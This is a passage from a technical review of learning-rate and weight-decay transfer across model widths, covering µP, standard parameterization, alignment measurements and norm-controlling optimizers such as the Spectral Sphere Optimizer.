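| 256 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
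| 1,024 | 0.002 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 4,096 | 0.001 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.008 |
| 65,536 | 0.00025 | 4 | 0.32 | 0.032 |

If runs with different random seeds vary by 0.01, the flat case looks like perfect transfer up to width 4,096, although the best η has already fallen fourfold. A coarse grid can hide the same drift even when the minimum is steep. If the developer tries only 0.0003, 0.003 and 0.03, the best of the three is 0.003 at the first three widths and changes only at 65,536.

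In *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, Ghosh, Wu and Bietti trained four-layer Llama-style transformers under µP at widths from 128 to 2,048. With Adam, the best learning rate at width 128 was essentially optimal for every wider model. With Muon, the best rate moved further, and the width-128 rate gave a noticeably worse loss in the widest models. Muon's best rate also drifted when they trained GPT-2 models on web text, but there the minimum was so flat that the transferred rate was still nearly optimal, and measuring only the extra loss from using that rate would have missed the drift.

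Even a fine grid cannot show that a slow drift has ended. In another of their experiments, they trained a two-layer ReLU network to predict whether a point lies outside a sphere. The best learning rate under µP kept rising slowly with width, and their fit put its speed of convergence right at the borderline where tuning a proxy saves no computation.

### What a clean result can hide

Whether the best learning rate transfers across widths depends on which loss the developer measures. Ghosh and colleagues trained two-layer networks on CIFAR-10, which contains small color images in ten classes, and ranked the validation images by how much their loss depended on the leading directions of the updates. For the 25% of images whose loss depended on these directions most, the best rate was nearly the same at every width. For the 5% whose loss depended on them least, which tended to be visually complex,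 the best rate fell clearly as the networks widened. A developer who tunes for average loss but cares about unusually hard inputs may therefore copy the wrong rate to a wider network.

A learning rate can also transfer cleanly while part of the network barely learns. In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, Haas and colleagues trained three-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with Adam and one learning rate for all layers. As the width n grew, the best rate fell roughly as 1/√n, a compromise between the input layer, which needs a constant rate, and the other layers, which need 1/n. When they froze the input layer at its random starting values, the best rate followed 1/n. Transfer under the 1/n rule was equally clear in two-layer networks where SGD trained only the output layer.

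Freezing layers removes the conflict between them, so it can make transfer look better. A sweep therefore also needs a log of each layer's updates and a comparison of the sweep's lowest loss with the lowest losses under other scaling rules.

### Three measures of transfer quality

Dayal Singh Kalra and Maissam Barkeshli put numbers on these concerns in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*. They work with ν = log₂ η because the loss rises gradually below the best learning rate and steeply above it, and the logarithm makes the curve more symmetric. Because of this asymmetry, a transferred rate that is too high usually raises the loss more than one that is too low by the same amount.

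They fit three power laws to the sweep:

best loss at width n = L_∞ + A·n^(−α)

best ν at width n = ν_∞ + B·n^(−β)

curvature of the loss at the minimum = C·n^γ

Together these predict the loss at any width and learning rate, and the quality of transfer comes down to three measures:

- **Predictability error, E:** the mean squared difference between the predicted and observed losses. If training is erratic, E is large and extrapolation is unreliable.
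- **Asymptotic loss gap, R(∞):** the difference between a scheme's L_∞ and the lowest L_∞ of any scheme in the comparison. It catches schemes that transfer well but train worse models.
- **Robustness exponent, κ = α − 2β + γ:** the rate at which the penalty for a mistaken learning rate grows or shrinks with width, compared with the loss that further widening could still remove.

Suppose a developer uses the limiting value ν_∞ at width n. The error is B·n^(−β), so the penalty is ½·C·n^γ·B²·n^(−2β). Dividing by the remaining loss gap, A·n^(−α), gives a relative penalty proportional to n^κ, where κ = α + γ − 2β. With α = β = 0.5 and γ = 0, κ is −0.5, and quadrupling the width halves the relative penalty. If β is only 0.1, κ is 0.3, and quadrupling the width raises the relative penalty by about half. When the curvature does not change with width, κ is negative exactly when β > α/2, which is the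 criterion of Ghosh and colleagues.

κ has limits as a guide. It describes errors that shrink along with the drift, as B·n^(−β) does. An error of fixed size, such as half a step on a coarse grid, costs an amount proportional to n^γ, and a negative κ gives no protection against it. The size of κ is also partly a product of the fitting. If the best rate hardly moves, the data fit a β near zero as well as a very large one. Kalra and Barkeshli choose the large value and cap all exponents at 2, so a strongly negative κ can reflect the cap.

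### Four changes between standard parameterization and µP

The comparison used 12-layer GPT-style transformers with AdamW, at eight widths from 128 to 2,048 and up to about a billion parameters. Each model trained for 10,000 steps on about 10 billion tokens of educational web text. At every width, the sweep covered 20 learning rates and eight weight decay strengths. Repeating it for 16 scaling schemes and two training regimes took about 41,000 runs, one per setting.

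Their version of standard parameterization already divides the single learning rate by n, so η/n applies to every layer. It differs from µP in four ways:

| Setting | Standard | µP |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding learning rate | η/n | η |
| Learning rate of normalization gains | η/n | η |
| Variance of initial output weights | 1/n | 1/n² |
| Attention divisor, for heads of size d | √d | d |

The 16 schemes are all the combinations of these choices. Standard parameterization did better than its reputation suggests. Its best rate converged to a finite value, its asymptotic loss was only slightly worse than µP's, and its κ was −3.505, compared with −2.640 for µP. It differed from µP mainly in being noisier. Training became unstable near the best learning rate, and the predictability error was about three times µP's 0.0034.

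Changing one setting at a time produced the following results:

| Change | From standard toward µP | From µP toward standard |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding learning rate | Instabilities disappear; matches µP on all three measures | Training becomes unstable |
| Rate of normalization gains | Error about ten times higher, but the best asymptotic loss of any scheme | Almost no effect |
| Initial output weights | Almost no effect | Unstable at small widths, robust at larger ones |
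| Attention divisor | No more stable; κ rises to 0.509 | Best rate falls with width; κ rises to 0.881 |

The embedding learning rate accounts for nearly all of µP's advantage in these runs. The attention result is harder to interpret. Every head had size 64 at every width, so switching the divisor changed the attention logits by a constant factor of eight and did not affect how they scale with width. The positive values of κ must come from that constant factor and its interaction with other layers, which the paper does not explain.

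If the width factors are the literal powers of n in the paper's table, µP's embedding learning rate is 128 times the hidden layers' rate at the narrowest width and 2,048 times at the widest. Switching to µP would then raise the embedding's rate at every width as well as change how it scales with width, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of a better scaling rule from that of a better constant.

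### Why the embedding matters so much

An embedding learning rate of η/n should slow training in wide models, but it is less obvious why it should also make training unstable. To find out when the damage occurs, Kalra and Barkeshli switched the embedding's rate partway through training. Lowering it from η to η/n in a µP model left a final loss gap of about 0.1 to 0.2, and earlier switches did more harm. Raising it early in a standard model removed the instabilities and improved the loss.

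Completely freezing the embedding hurt both schemes, but it hurt µP much more than standard parameterization. The later layers evidently could not make up for random token vectors. However, at small widths, where the embedding holds most of the parameters, standard models with frozen embeddings beat unfrozen ones with the same number of trainable parameters.

Convolutional networks trained on images with Adam behaved in much the same way. Under standard parameterization, the best η rose with width, so the actual rate, η/n, fell more slowly than 1/n. Giving the input layer a constant rate removed most of this increase, while shrinking the initial output weights had little effect.

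The paper gives two reasons why the output initialization matters less than the embedding's learning rate. First, the embedding's output changes only through its own update, so nothing else can correct a badly scaled rate, while the initial output weights contribute to only one of the three terms that change the logits, and how that term grows depends on alignment. Second, large output weights make the loss more sharply curved at first, but warmup, which raises the learning rate gradually at the start of training, steers training into flatter regions.

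### The objections to µP's assumptions

Kalra and Barkeshli argue that the usual derivation of µP cannot explain why it works, because real training breaks its assumptions:

- **Few steps, large width.** The derivation covers runs that are short relative to the width, but theirs had 10,000 steps at widths of at most 2,048. If the amount of text grows with the number of parameters, as developers often arrange, the number of steps grows as n².
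- **Full alignment.** They cite Everett and colleagues' finding that alignment starts low and never becomes complete.
- **A fixed dataset and no warmup.** In their µP runs, a warmup of 1% to 5% of training gave curves too noisy to compare across widths. At 10% the minima lined up, and they used 20% in the main experiments.

The objection about the number of training steps is more serious than the one about alignment. Haas and colleagues found that alignment barely depended on width, which largely answers the alignment objection, but there is no comparable evidence for runs that get longer as the model widens.

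In the second training regime, with 20 tokens per parameter, most schemes reached nearly the same asymptotic loss, and κ was negative without weight decay. As weight decay increased, κ moved toward zero for most schemes, and µP's best rate drifted downward with width. Scaling the per-step decay as 1/n² mostly removed the drift, but it also changed the shape of the loss curves, so it is not yet a usable rule. In the fixed-length runs, weight decay made the loss more predictable but raised the asymptotic loss gap from about 0.01 to about 1 at the strongest setting.

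All of this rests on one dataset, one depth, one optimizer for the transformers and one random seed per setting.

### Why learning rates that fall as 1/√n stay stable

In theory, networks in standard parameterization train stably only with learning rates of order 1/n, where n is the width, and at those rates training is lazy, meaning the features barely change. In practice, the best learning rates often fall much more slowly with width, and the networks learn features well. Haas and colleagues plotted the learning rates that OpenAI published for its GPT-3 models against the models' widths and found an exponent of −0.648, so a model four times wider used a learning rate only about 2.5 times smaller.

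The loss function explains the gap, at least for SGD. They tested two other explanations and rejected both. Alignment did not weaken enough with width to account for the gap. Early instabilities that training later repairs could not account for it either, because a two-layer linear network with squared error still needed a learning rate of order 1/n.

With squared error, the gradient with respect to an output is the output minus its target, so a large error produces a large correction. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models and classifiers, no entry of this gradient exceeds 1 in size, however large the logits become.

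With squared error, an SGD step at a learning rate of 0.05/√n multiplies an output layer's error by 1 − 0.05·√n, where n is the width and the layer's input has an RMS of 1. This factor is −0.6 at width 1,024, so the error shrinks, and −5.4 at width 16,384, so training diverges. With cross-entropy, one step moves a logit by at most 1.6 at the smaller width and 6.4 at the larger. The wider model's predictions become extreme, but the next step still moves a logit by at most 6.4.

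The limit then comes from the hidden layers. Gradients reach them through the output weights, which start at a size of about 1/√n. One step of SGD adds terms of about the size of the learning rate to those weights. A rate of 1/√n keeps the output weights, and so the hidden gradients, at the same order. A rate that shrinks more slowly lets both grow, and the growth compounds from step to step. For SGD on fully connected networks with at least one square hidden matrix, Haas and colleagues prove that there are three regimes when the rate scales as n^(−a):

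| Exponent a | Logits | Hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | Stable | Features stop changing as width grows |
| From ½ up to 1 | Grow as n^(1−a) | Stable; features change by about n^(½−a) |
| Below ½ | Diverge | Diverge |

The middle regime, called controlled divergence, does not exist for squared error, where any exponent below 1 causes a blowup. At a = ½, hidden layers learn equally fast at every width, but the input layer's updates still shrink as 1/n.

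The experiments were consistent with this. In eight-layer image classifiers and small GPT models trained with SGD and cross-entropy, the largest stable learning rate fell roughly as 1/√n, and the best learning rate fell with it. With squared error, the image classifiers needed a learning rate that scaled as 1/n.

Adam already normalizes the gradient, so hidden layers need a learning rate proportional to 1/n. The best rate for deep image classifiers followed that rule. In transformers up to width 4,096, the best AdamW rate fell only as about 1/√n, but its scaling moved toward 1/n when Haas and colleagues stopped training the normalization gains. They interpret this as a compromise between the gains and embeddings, which favor a constant rate, and the hidden matrices, which favor 1/n. The theorem does not cover this case, and the transformer sweeps with Adam used one seed.

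### Why Everett's rule failed on images

Everett and colleagues had recommended combining standard initial weights with µP's learning rates, which worked well in their language models. Haas and colleagues tested this combination on image datasets and on synthetic two-class data, training for one pass through the data. The best learning rate fell with width under both SGD and Adam, often close to 1/√n. The largest stable rate did not change with width, so instability did not cause the drop.

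They suggest that the cause is the standard output initialization. When a network has far fewer outputs than hidden components, as image classifiers do but language models do not, this initialization lets the logits change by an amount that grows as √n. This growth eventually outweighs the effect of the output layer's updates, so wide and narrow models no longer train alike. Cross-entropy keeps training stable, but the best learning rate need not stay the same across widths. It is still unclear why the best rate falls in this particular way.

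Whether the best learning rate transfers also depends on training length. After 20 passes through CIFAR-10, the best rate no longer depended on width in ReLU networks with at least three layers. A transfer test can therefore fail with short runs but pass with full-length ones, and the reverse may also happen.

These results seem to conflict with those from Kalra and Barkeshli's convolutional networks. Those networks have no normalization or attention, so their standard scheme with a higher learning rate for the input layer is the same rule, and it removed most of the drift. The architectures differ and the training lengths may too, but neither paper tests which difference is responsible.

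### Do these results make operator-norm rules unnecessary?

Kalra and Barkeshli conclude that µP imposes more conditions than necessary, and that correcting the embedding learning rate alone gives comparable transfer. Haas and colleagues show that training can succeed even when logit changes grow with width, which the RMS-to-infinity norm is meant to prevent.

A defender of operator norms can answer that the corrected scheme uses exactly the learning rates that the operator-norm rule gives Adam for the three types of matrix. In the scheme that trained erratically, the embedding updates shrank in the 1-to-RMS norm as the model widened. None of the 16 schemes changed the hidden or output learning rates, so there is no evidence from this study that those layers could do without the 1/n factor.

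The initial output weights count partly against the rule. Standard weights barely break it in the RMS-to-RMS norm, which rises from about 1.05 at width 128 to 1.20 at width 2,048 with a vocabulary of 50,304. But their RMS-to-infinity norm rises from about 11 to 45, and transfer did not suffer. The largest logit change that this norm allows apparently did not determine how well the learning rate transferred at these widths.

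The reply to Haas and colleagues is that stable training does not guarantee transfer. Under standard parameterization, the best exponent for scaling a single learning rate with width ranged from about 0 to −1, depending on depth, optimizer, loss and whether the gains were trainable. A developer would have to measure it again for each new architecture, using the sweeps that transfer is supposed to avoid. This unpredictability is one reason Haas and colleagues still prefer µP's learning rates.

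A constant update norm is not enough to make the best learning rate transfer, either. Ghosh and colleagues also tested Dion, a relative of Muon that orthogonalizes only a chosen number of directions. When they set that number to half the width, the best learning rate drifted much as it did with Muon. Capping it at 128 greatly improved transfer. Orthogonalizing fewer directions leaves the spectral norm of the update essentially unchanged, so the difference must come from how many directions the update spreads over, which the spectral norm does not measure.

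## Alignment, weight growth and weight decay over long runs

The width rules for learning rates come from an analysis of the first training steps, when the weights are close to their random initial values. A real run lasts tens of thousands of steps, and by the end the weights may consist mostly of accumulated updates, so their size depends more on the optimizer's settings than on the initialization. The same learning rate then has a different effect, and weight decay matters as much as the learning rate.

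### How updates accumulate

A constant update norm limits the size of each step but not the total movement over many steps. If T updates of size η all point in the same direction, the weights move by ηT. If the directions are independent, most of the movement cancels and the weights move by about η√T.

The small transformer from the worked example has a width of 256 and an Adam learning rate of 0.001. Its square hidden matrices start with an RMS entry of 0.0625, and Adam moves each weight by about 0.001 per step. The accumulated update would match the initial weights in size after 63 steps if every step had the same direction, and after about 3,900 if the steps were independent. At width 4,096, µP lowers the learning rate to 0.0000625 and the initial RMS is 0.0156, so this would take 250 and 62,500 steps, respectively.

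If updates are independent, this number of steps grows in proportion to the width. When run length grows as the square of the width, wider models therefore still move far from their initial weights, even though their updates are smaller.

### The balance between updates and decay

With weight decay of strength λ, each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ and then adds the update. Kosson and colleagues assume that the update is perpendicular to the current weights, as independent updates are on average. By Pythagoras, the RMS entry of the weights, ρ, then follows

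new ρ² = (1 − ηλ)²·ρ² + η²

Decay removes an amount proportional to ρ², while the update always adds η². Large weights therefore shrink and small weights grow until the two effects cancel, which happens at

ρ² = η² / (2ηλ − η²λ²) ≈ η/(2λ)

The equilibrium weight norm is thus proportional to √(η/λ), and the initial weights no longer affect it. Dividing the update size η by ρ gives the relative update, the size of the update as a fraction of the weights:

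η/ρ ≈ √(2ηλ)

In the width-256 model with λ = 0.1, the weights settle at an RMS of 0.071 and each update is 1.4% of their size. The distance between ρ² and its equilibrium value shrinks by a factor of e every 1/(2ηλ) steps, or 5,000 steps here.

This result depends heavily on the updates being independent. If every update pointed the same way, decay would balance them only at ρ = 1/λ, which is 10 in this example, about 140 times the value for independent updates. According to Kosson and colleagues, weights in real training often stabilize near the value for independent updates, but the formula is poor at predicting how quickly they get there. Momentum breaks the independence assumption, as do gradients that stay similar from step to step.

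### Why the relative update matters

A layer is scale-invariant if multiplying its weights by a positive constant leaves the network's output unchanged, so only the direction of the weights affects the output. This happens, for example, when a normalization step directly follows the layer.

Suppose such a layer has two weights, (3, 4), with a length of 5. A perpendicular update of length 0.5 turns them by 5.7 degrees. The weights (6, 8) produce the same outputs, but the same update turns them by only 2.9 degrees. The effective learning rate therefore falls as the weights grow and rises as they shrink.

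Without weight decay, ρ² grows by η² per step, and the relative update eventually falls as 1/√t, where t is the number of steps. After 10,000 steps it is about 1% regardless of η, as long as the accumulated updates are much larger than the initial weights.

Transformers are only partly scale-invariant. Kosson and colleagues trained transformers with one learnable gain at the start of each attention and feed-forward block. When weight decay changed the size of the matrix that produces the query vectors, this gain adjusted to cancel the change almost exactly. But the block had no gain for its output matrix, so weight decay still changed how much the block added to the hidden vector.

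### Two ways of scaling weight decay

In the common PyTorch version of AdamW, the decay per step is ηλ, so when µP divides the learning rate by the width ratio r, it also divides the decay by r. Kosson and colleagues call this standard scaling. The alternative, independent weight decay, multiplies λ by r so that ηλ stays constant. The original AdamW also kept the decay independent of the learning rate, because it multiplied the weights by 1 − λ.

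At equilibrium, standard scaling makes relative updates shrink as 1/√r, while independent scaling keeps them equal at every width. µP's own assumptions favor the first. To see why, define the alignment of a matrix A with a batch of inputs X as ‖AX‖/(‖A‖·‖X‖), using Frobenius norms throughout. For one layer,

relative change in output = (update alignment / weight alignment) × relative update

Initial weights are random, so their alignment is about 1/√n at width n. If updates are fully aligned, the quotient of the two alignments is √n, and the relative update has to shrink as 1/√n to compensate. µP's learning rates do this at the start, when the weights have size 1/√n and the updates 1/n. (Kosson and colleagues call the quotient an alignment ratio, but it compares two alignments, while the ratio in the coordinate checks compares a layer's movement with its operator-norm limit.)

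### What happened in full-length runs

Kosson and colleagues measured both alignments throughout training. They trained LLaMA models with 20 blocks at widths from 128 to 2,048, up to about a billion parameters. Each run lasted 20,000 steps of about a million tokens, or 21 billion in total. They used standard initial weights with µP's learning rates, the combination Everett and colleagues recommended.

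µP's assumptions held only briefly. The quotient began at a high, width-dependent value and quickly fell to about 1 at both the narrowest and the widest setting. Halfway through training it was close to 1 in every layer of the models they compared, whereas µP's assumptions give about 45 for most layers at width 2,048. If the quotient is 1 at every width, equal relative updates produce equal relative changes in the output, and independent weight decay provides them.

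The learning-rate sweeps agree. The table gives the best base learning rate at each width, with the validation loss in parentheses.

| Width | Independent decay | Standard decay | No decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.008 (4.030) | 0.008 (4.032) | 0.016 (4.037) |
| 256 | 0.008 (3.607) | 0.016 (3.597) | 0.032 (3.634) |
| 512 | 0.016 (3.263) | 0.032 (3.258) | 0.064 (3.283) |
| 1,024 | 0.008 (2.991) | 0.032 (2.989) | 0.064 (3.012) |
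| 2,048 | 0.008 (2.801) | 0.064 (2.798) | 0.064 (2.815) |

With standard decay, the best learning rate rose eightfold. Keeping the equilibrium relative update constant would have required a sixteenfold rise, so the equilibrium explains most but not all of the drift. Independent decay makes the best learning rate predictable, but the two kinds of decay give nearly identical losses, so a developer who could retune at full width would get an equally good model with either.

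A second experiment separates relative updates from the other effects of weight decay. Kosson and colleagues used an optimizer that rescales the weights to their initial size after every step, so the learning rate sets the relative update directly. The best rate fell with width in runs of 100 steps, much as µP predicts, but barely changed with width in runs of 1,000 and 20,000 steps.

The alignment results also held for 50-layer image classifiers trained on ImageNet, but the learning rate transferred less well. As those networks widened under independent decay, the learning rate that gave the lowest training loss fell, while the one that gave the lowest validation loss rose. Kosson and colleagues suspect that larger learning rates also act as regularization.

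### Why updates lose their alignment

In the update from a batch of B examples, only an example's own term is sure to align with that example's input. The other B − 1 terms are each weaker by a factor of about √n, but they add randomly to a sum about √B times as large as a single one, so together they dominate once B is much larger than n.

µP's theory lets the width go to infinity while the batch stays fixed, so it never reaches this case. In a language model every token counts as an example, so the batches in these experiments had B = 1,048,576, against at most 6,144 inputs to any layer.

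How much this matters depends on how similar the examples' gradients are. Let φ be the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the squared length of the average gradient divided by the mean squared deviation of single-example gradients from it. For a simple random model, Kosson and colleagues find

update alignment ≈ √(1/n + 1/B + φ/(1 + φ))

With φ = 0.1, the alignment is 0.31 at width 128 and 0.30 at width 2,048, so it hardly depends on width. With φ = 0.0001, it falls from 0.089 to 0.024 between the same widths. Examples agree strongly early in training, when the model is learning simple regularities, and less later. This would explain why µP's assumption holds at first and then fails.

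After enough weight decay, the weights are a sum of recent updates, so they align with the inputs about as well as the updates do. This pushes the quotient toward 1.

### µP as a warmup

Kosson and colleagues argue that µP's lower learning rates act as a warmup, which would explain why they help even if relative updates should be equal at every width for most of training. Two runs at the same width, one with learning rate η and weight decay λ and the other with η/r and rλ, settle at the same relative update because the product ηλ is the same, but the first update of the second run is r times smaller.

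In the worked example at width 4,096, µP's learning rate makes the first update 0.4% of the size of the weights. The relative update stays near 0.4% if λ is left at 0.1, but climbs to 1.4%, the same equilibrium as in the proxy, if λ is raised to 1.6.

To test this reading, Kosson and colleagues dropped µP's scaling and tried other warmups at widths 128, 512 and 2,048. With an ordinary linear warmup over the first 10% of training, the best learning rate halved from width 128 to 512 and was the same at 2,048. Lengthening the linear warmup to 50% did not help. Adding an exponential warmup that started r times lower kept the best rate at 0.008 at all three widths, although training was somewhat less stable at high rates than with µP.

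The extra warmup improved transfer but not the final loss. At width 2,048, the run with no µP scaling and the ordinary warmup had the lowest loss, 2.785. µP with independent decay reached 2.792, and the exponential schedules reached 2.800 to 2.808. Differences this small could be noise. The tests support the idea that µP's main benefit in long runs comes early, but µP with independent decay is still the simpler method.

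### Three measurements of alignment

*Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* also rejects µP's alignment assumption, but because alignment is low early in training and never becomes full. Kosson and colleagues found that alignment starts high and then falls, but their finding is about a different quantity.

The 2026 paper relies on the log alignment ratio of Everett and colleagues, which describes the whole weight matrix and does not measure how well a single update aligns with the inputs. The ratio equals 1 + log_n(α), where α is the weight alignment as Kosson and colleagues define it. In any randomly initialized network, α starts at 1/√n, so the ratio starts at 0.5. Kosson and colleagues also measured this starting value for weight alignment, but found that update alignment started high.

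Moritz Haas and colleagues found that the alignment between updates and inputs hardly depended on width, a conflict that is harder to resolve. They divided the total change in the weights since initialization by its operator norm, whereas Kosson and colleagues used the update from a single step and its Frobenius norm. Noise in a single update spreads over many directions, which raises the Frobenius norm much more than the operator norm, and it partly cancels as updates accumulate. Both measurements can therefore be correct. Kosson and colleagues suggest that the difference between one step and the total may explain the disagreement, but no one has computed both measures on the same runs.

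In the 2026 paper, Kalra and Barkeshli also dispute that weight decay is central. Their most stable schemes transferred well without it, and adding it did not fix a scheme that trained erratically. The first result is weaker evidence than it appears, because relative updates become independent of the learning rate even without decay, as the 1/√t formula shows. In their main experiments with decay, they scaled λ to keep ηλ constant across widths, and in a further test they made ηλ shrink as 1/n². Both choices differ from the standard scaling that failed for Kosson and colleagues, in which ηλ shrinks as 1/n.

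### How fast should weight decay grow with width?

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning*, propose decaying weights more slowly than independent decay does, to keep each layer's gain constant across widths once the weights reach equilibrium. A layer's gain is the RMS of its output divided by the RMS of its input.

At a fixed width of 512, they confirmed the formula for the weight norm. Doubling λ reduced both the gains and the singular values by a factor of about √2, and scaling η and λ together left them nearly unchanged. When they varied the width n, the largest singular values grew as √(η/λ)·n^0.75. This exponent is halfway between the 0.5 expected for matrices of independent random entries and the 1 expected for rank-one matrices. Keeping the singular values constant requires √(η/λ) to shrink as n^(−0.75). Since µP already scales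 η as 1/n, λ has to grow as √n.

In the worked example, λ is 0.1 at width 256, and the learning rate falls from 0.001 at that width to 0.0000625 at width 4,096. The table below gives the equilibrium values at width 4,096 under each possible rule. The last column assumes that the exponent of 0.75 still holds at that width.

| Rule for λ | λ at 4,096 | Weight RMS, 256 → 4,096 | Relative update, 256 → 4,096 | Change in gain |
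|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.1 | 0.071 → 0.018 | 1.4% → 0.35% | doubles |
| Proportional to √n | 0.4 | 0.071 → 0.0088 | 1.4% → 0.71% | none |
| Proportional to n | 1.6 | 0.071 → 0.0044 | 1.4% → 1.4% | halves |

No rule keeps both the relative update and the gain constant. The gain has no effect on the output of a perfectly scale-invariant layer, so this case favors making λ proportional to n. The gain matters more where no normalization or learnable gain corrects the layer's output.

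Fan and colleagues tested their rule on LLaMA-style models from width 256 (about 19 million parameters) to width 2,048 (about 500 million). Each model trained for 20,000 steps, and the best base learning rate and weight decay stayed the same across widths. However, they ran these hyperparameter sweeps only under their own rule. They compared their rule with others using singular values, so the experiment does not show that λ proportional to n would have transferred worse.

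Another of their results suggests that such a comparison is unlikely to produce a clear winner. In a grid of settings, the lowest loss came at a learning rate of 0.02 and a weight decay of 0.075, but losses were almost identical along a diagonal ridge where higher decay went with a lower learning rate. The equilibrium formula predicts such a ridge if the product ηλ matters most. A somewhat wrong decay rule would therefore mostly shift the best learning rate. Over their range of widths, the shift between the √n rule and the linear rule would be less than a factor of three.

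Fan and colleagues also reproduced the √n rule in a two-layer network with random inputs and gradients, and take this as evidence that the rule comes from the architecture and not the data. They kept the number of attention heads fixed, so each head grew with width, whereas Kosson and colleagues kept the head size fixed and added heads. Fan and colleagues caution that other architectures might need a different exponent.

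### Holding the weights at a fixed size

An optimizer can control the size of the weights directly instead of relying on weight decay to reach an equilibrium. Direct control is useful even at a single width, because the equilibrium norm √(η/2λ) changes with the learning rate. If a schedule lowers η tenfold while λ stays constant, the equilibrium norm falls by a factor of about 3.2, so the relative update falls by the same factor instead of a factor of 10.

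One remedy keeps weight decay but weakens it along with the learning rate. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) multiplies λ by η/η_max, where η_max is the peak learning rate. The equilibrium norm is then √(η_max/2λ) throughout the run, and the relative update falls in proportion to η. In Muon runs with a 932-million-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks, the weight norm stayed roughly constant under this rule. The model matched the best validation loss of the constant-decay run in 264,000 steps, while the constant-decay run took 374,000. Both runs used the same hyperparameters, so the comparison does not show how constant decay would perform with its own best settings.

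Xie and colleagues drop weight decay for the hidden matrices altogether. They describe Muon as only half aligned with the spectral condition, because it fixes the norm of each update but lets the weights drift. Their Spectral Sphere Optimizer holds the spectral norm of every hidden matrix at R = c·√(fan-out/fan-in), where c is a constant that the developer tunes. Scion's constrained form only keeps the weights below a limit. At each step, the Spectral Sphere Optimizer does the following:

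1. It finds the largest singular value of the weights, and the matching pair of singular vectors u₁ and v₁, by power iteration.
2. It rescales the weights so that this singular value equals R.
3. It searches for a number s such that orthogonalizing the averaged gradient plus s·u₁v₁ᵀ gives an update with no component along u₁v₁ᵀ. To first order, such an update leaves the largest singular value unchanged.
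4. It multiplies the update by η·R and subtracts it.

The ratio of the update's spectral norm to that of the weights is then η at every step, so it does not have to reach an equilibrium first. This constrains only the largest singular values. The smaller ones can still grow or shrink, so the relative update in the Frobenius norm, which Kosson and colleagues use, can change during training.

Xie and colleagues tested transfer at widths of 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 (70 million to 1.8 billion parameters), with 30 billion tokens per run and nine learning rates. The best learning rate was stable across widths for their optimizer but drifted for Muon and AdamW. The AdamW result is not a fair test of µP, because all three optimizers used the scaling factor √(fan-out/fan-in). This factor is 1 for a square matrix at any width, so it leaves out the division by width that Adam needs.

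Ghosh and colleagues linked the drift in Muon's best learning rate to the many directions over which the optimizer spreads each update. The Spectral Sphere Optimizer also stretches all directions equally, yet its best learning rate did not drift. This suggests that the uncontrolled size of Muon's weights contributes to the drift.

In a larger test, they trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens with a learning rate of 0.005, the best value for AdamW, although Muon and the Spectral Sphere Optimizer both do better at 0.01. Muon still matched AdamW's final validation loss in 12% fewer steps, and the Spectral Sphere Optimizer in 19% fewer. Average accuracy on standard benchmarks was 54.8% for AdamW, 55.3% for Muon and 56.4% for the Spectral Sphere Optimizer.

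The search for s makes each step slower. A step took 7.67 seconds, compared with 6.88 for Muon and 6.73 for AdamW. The Spectral Sphere Optimizer needed fewer steps than Muon to reach the same loss, but its slower steps erased that advantage. Based on time per step multiplied by the number of steps, it took about 8% less time than AdamW, while Muon took about 10% less.

Xie and colleagues also tested MuonSphere, which rescales the weights but skips the search. It was only 1% slower per step than Muon and averaged 56.2% on the benchmarks, so most of the accuracy gain over Muon seems to come from fixing the size of the weights rather than from the more elaborate update.

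## The output layer's RMS-to-infinity norm at the best settings

When an optimizer leaves the weights free to grow, their final size depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the number of steps. Filatov and colleagues trained language models with Scion over a grid of learning rates and batch sizes to find out whether the best runs end at a particular size, which they measured as the RMS-to-infinity norm of the output layer's weights. The runs with the lowest loss ended with a norm of about 128 (2⁷) across a 64-fold range in the amount of training text and a range of model widths and depths. The researchers call this norm transfer. The study appeared in October 2025, and they make the same claim for Adam in the version for a 2026 machine-learning conference.

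### From updates to weights

The norm in this study belongs to the weights W, whereas µP and Scion's duality maps control the norm of each update. The two are linked because the final weights are the initial weights plus every update:

W = W₀ + η·(D₁ + D₂ + … + D_T)

Here η is the learning rate, T is the number of steps, and each D is the output of the duality map and has an RMS-to-infinity norm of 1. The initial weights W₀ also have norm 1.

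For example, training on 8.6 billion tokens in batches of 128 sequences of 4,096 tokens takes 16,384 steps. At a learning rate of 1/16, which is one of the rates in the study, the final norm could range from about 8 if the steps are independent (η√T) to about 1,000 if they are aligned (ηT). If the final norm is 128, the initial weights have almost no influence left.

The output layer's input has an RMS of 1 in these models, so no logit can exceed the norm of the output weights in absolute value. At the start of training, every logit lies between −1 and 1, and the loss is 11.765, about what a uniform guess over 128,256 tokens gives. To assign a probability of ½ to one token, a model must put its logit about 11.8 above all the others, which requires a norm of at least 6. So the norm has to grow, but this does not explain why it should reach 128.

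### The experiment

All the models use the Llama 3 architecture, and most of the runs use a small proxy model.

| Model | Width | Layers | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | 256 | 4 | 69 million | 2.1 to 137 billion |
| 4 times wider | 1,024 | 4 | 314 million | 8.6 billion |
| 12 times wider | 3,072 | 4 | 1.3 billion | 8.6 billion |
| 8 times deeper | 256 | 32 | 91 million | 8.6 billion |
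| 32 times deeper | 256 | 128 | 168 million | 8.6 billion |

The main runs used Scion without momentum or weight decay, which left only the learning rate and batch size to tune. The learning rate was constant within each run, so a single long run gave results for several amounts of text. The learning rates tested were spaced by a factor of √2 for the proxy and 2 for the larger models. Batch sizes started at 32 sequences and doubled from there.

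For each batch size and amount of text, Filatov and colleagues plotted training loss against final output norm, with one point per learning rate. The lowest points were noisy, so they fitted a parabola to the logarithms of loss and norm. The fit used the seven points nearest the minimum and had to pass through the starting point, where the norm is 1 and the loss 11.765. They then compared the minima across batch sizes.

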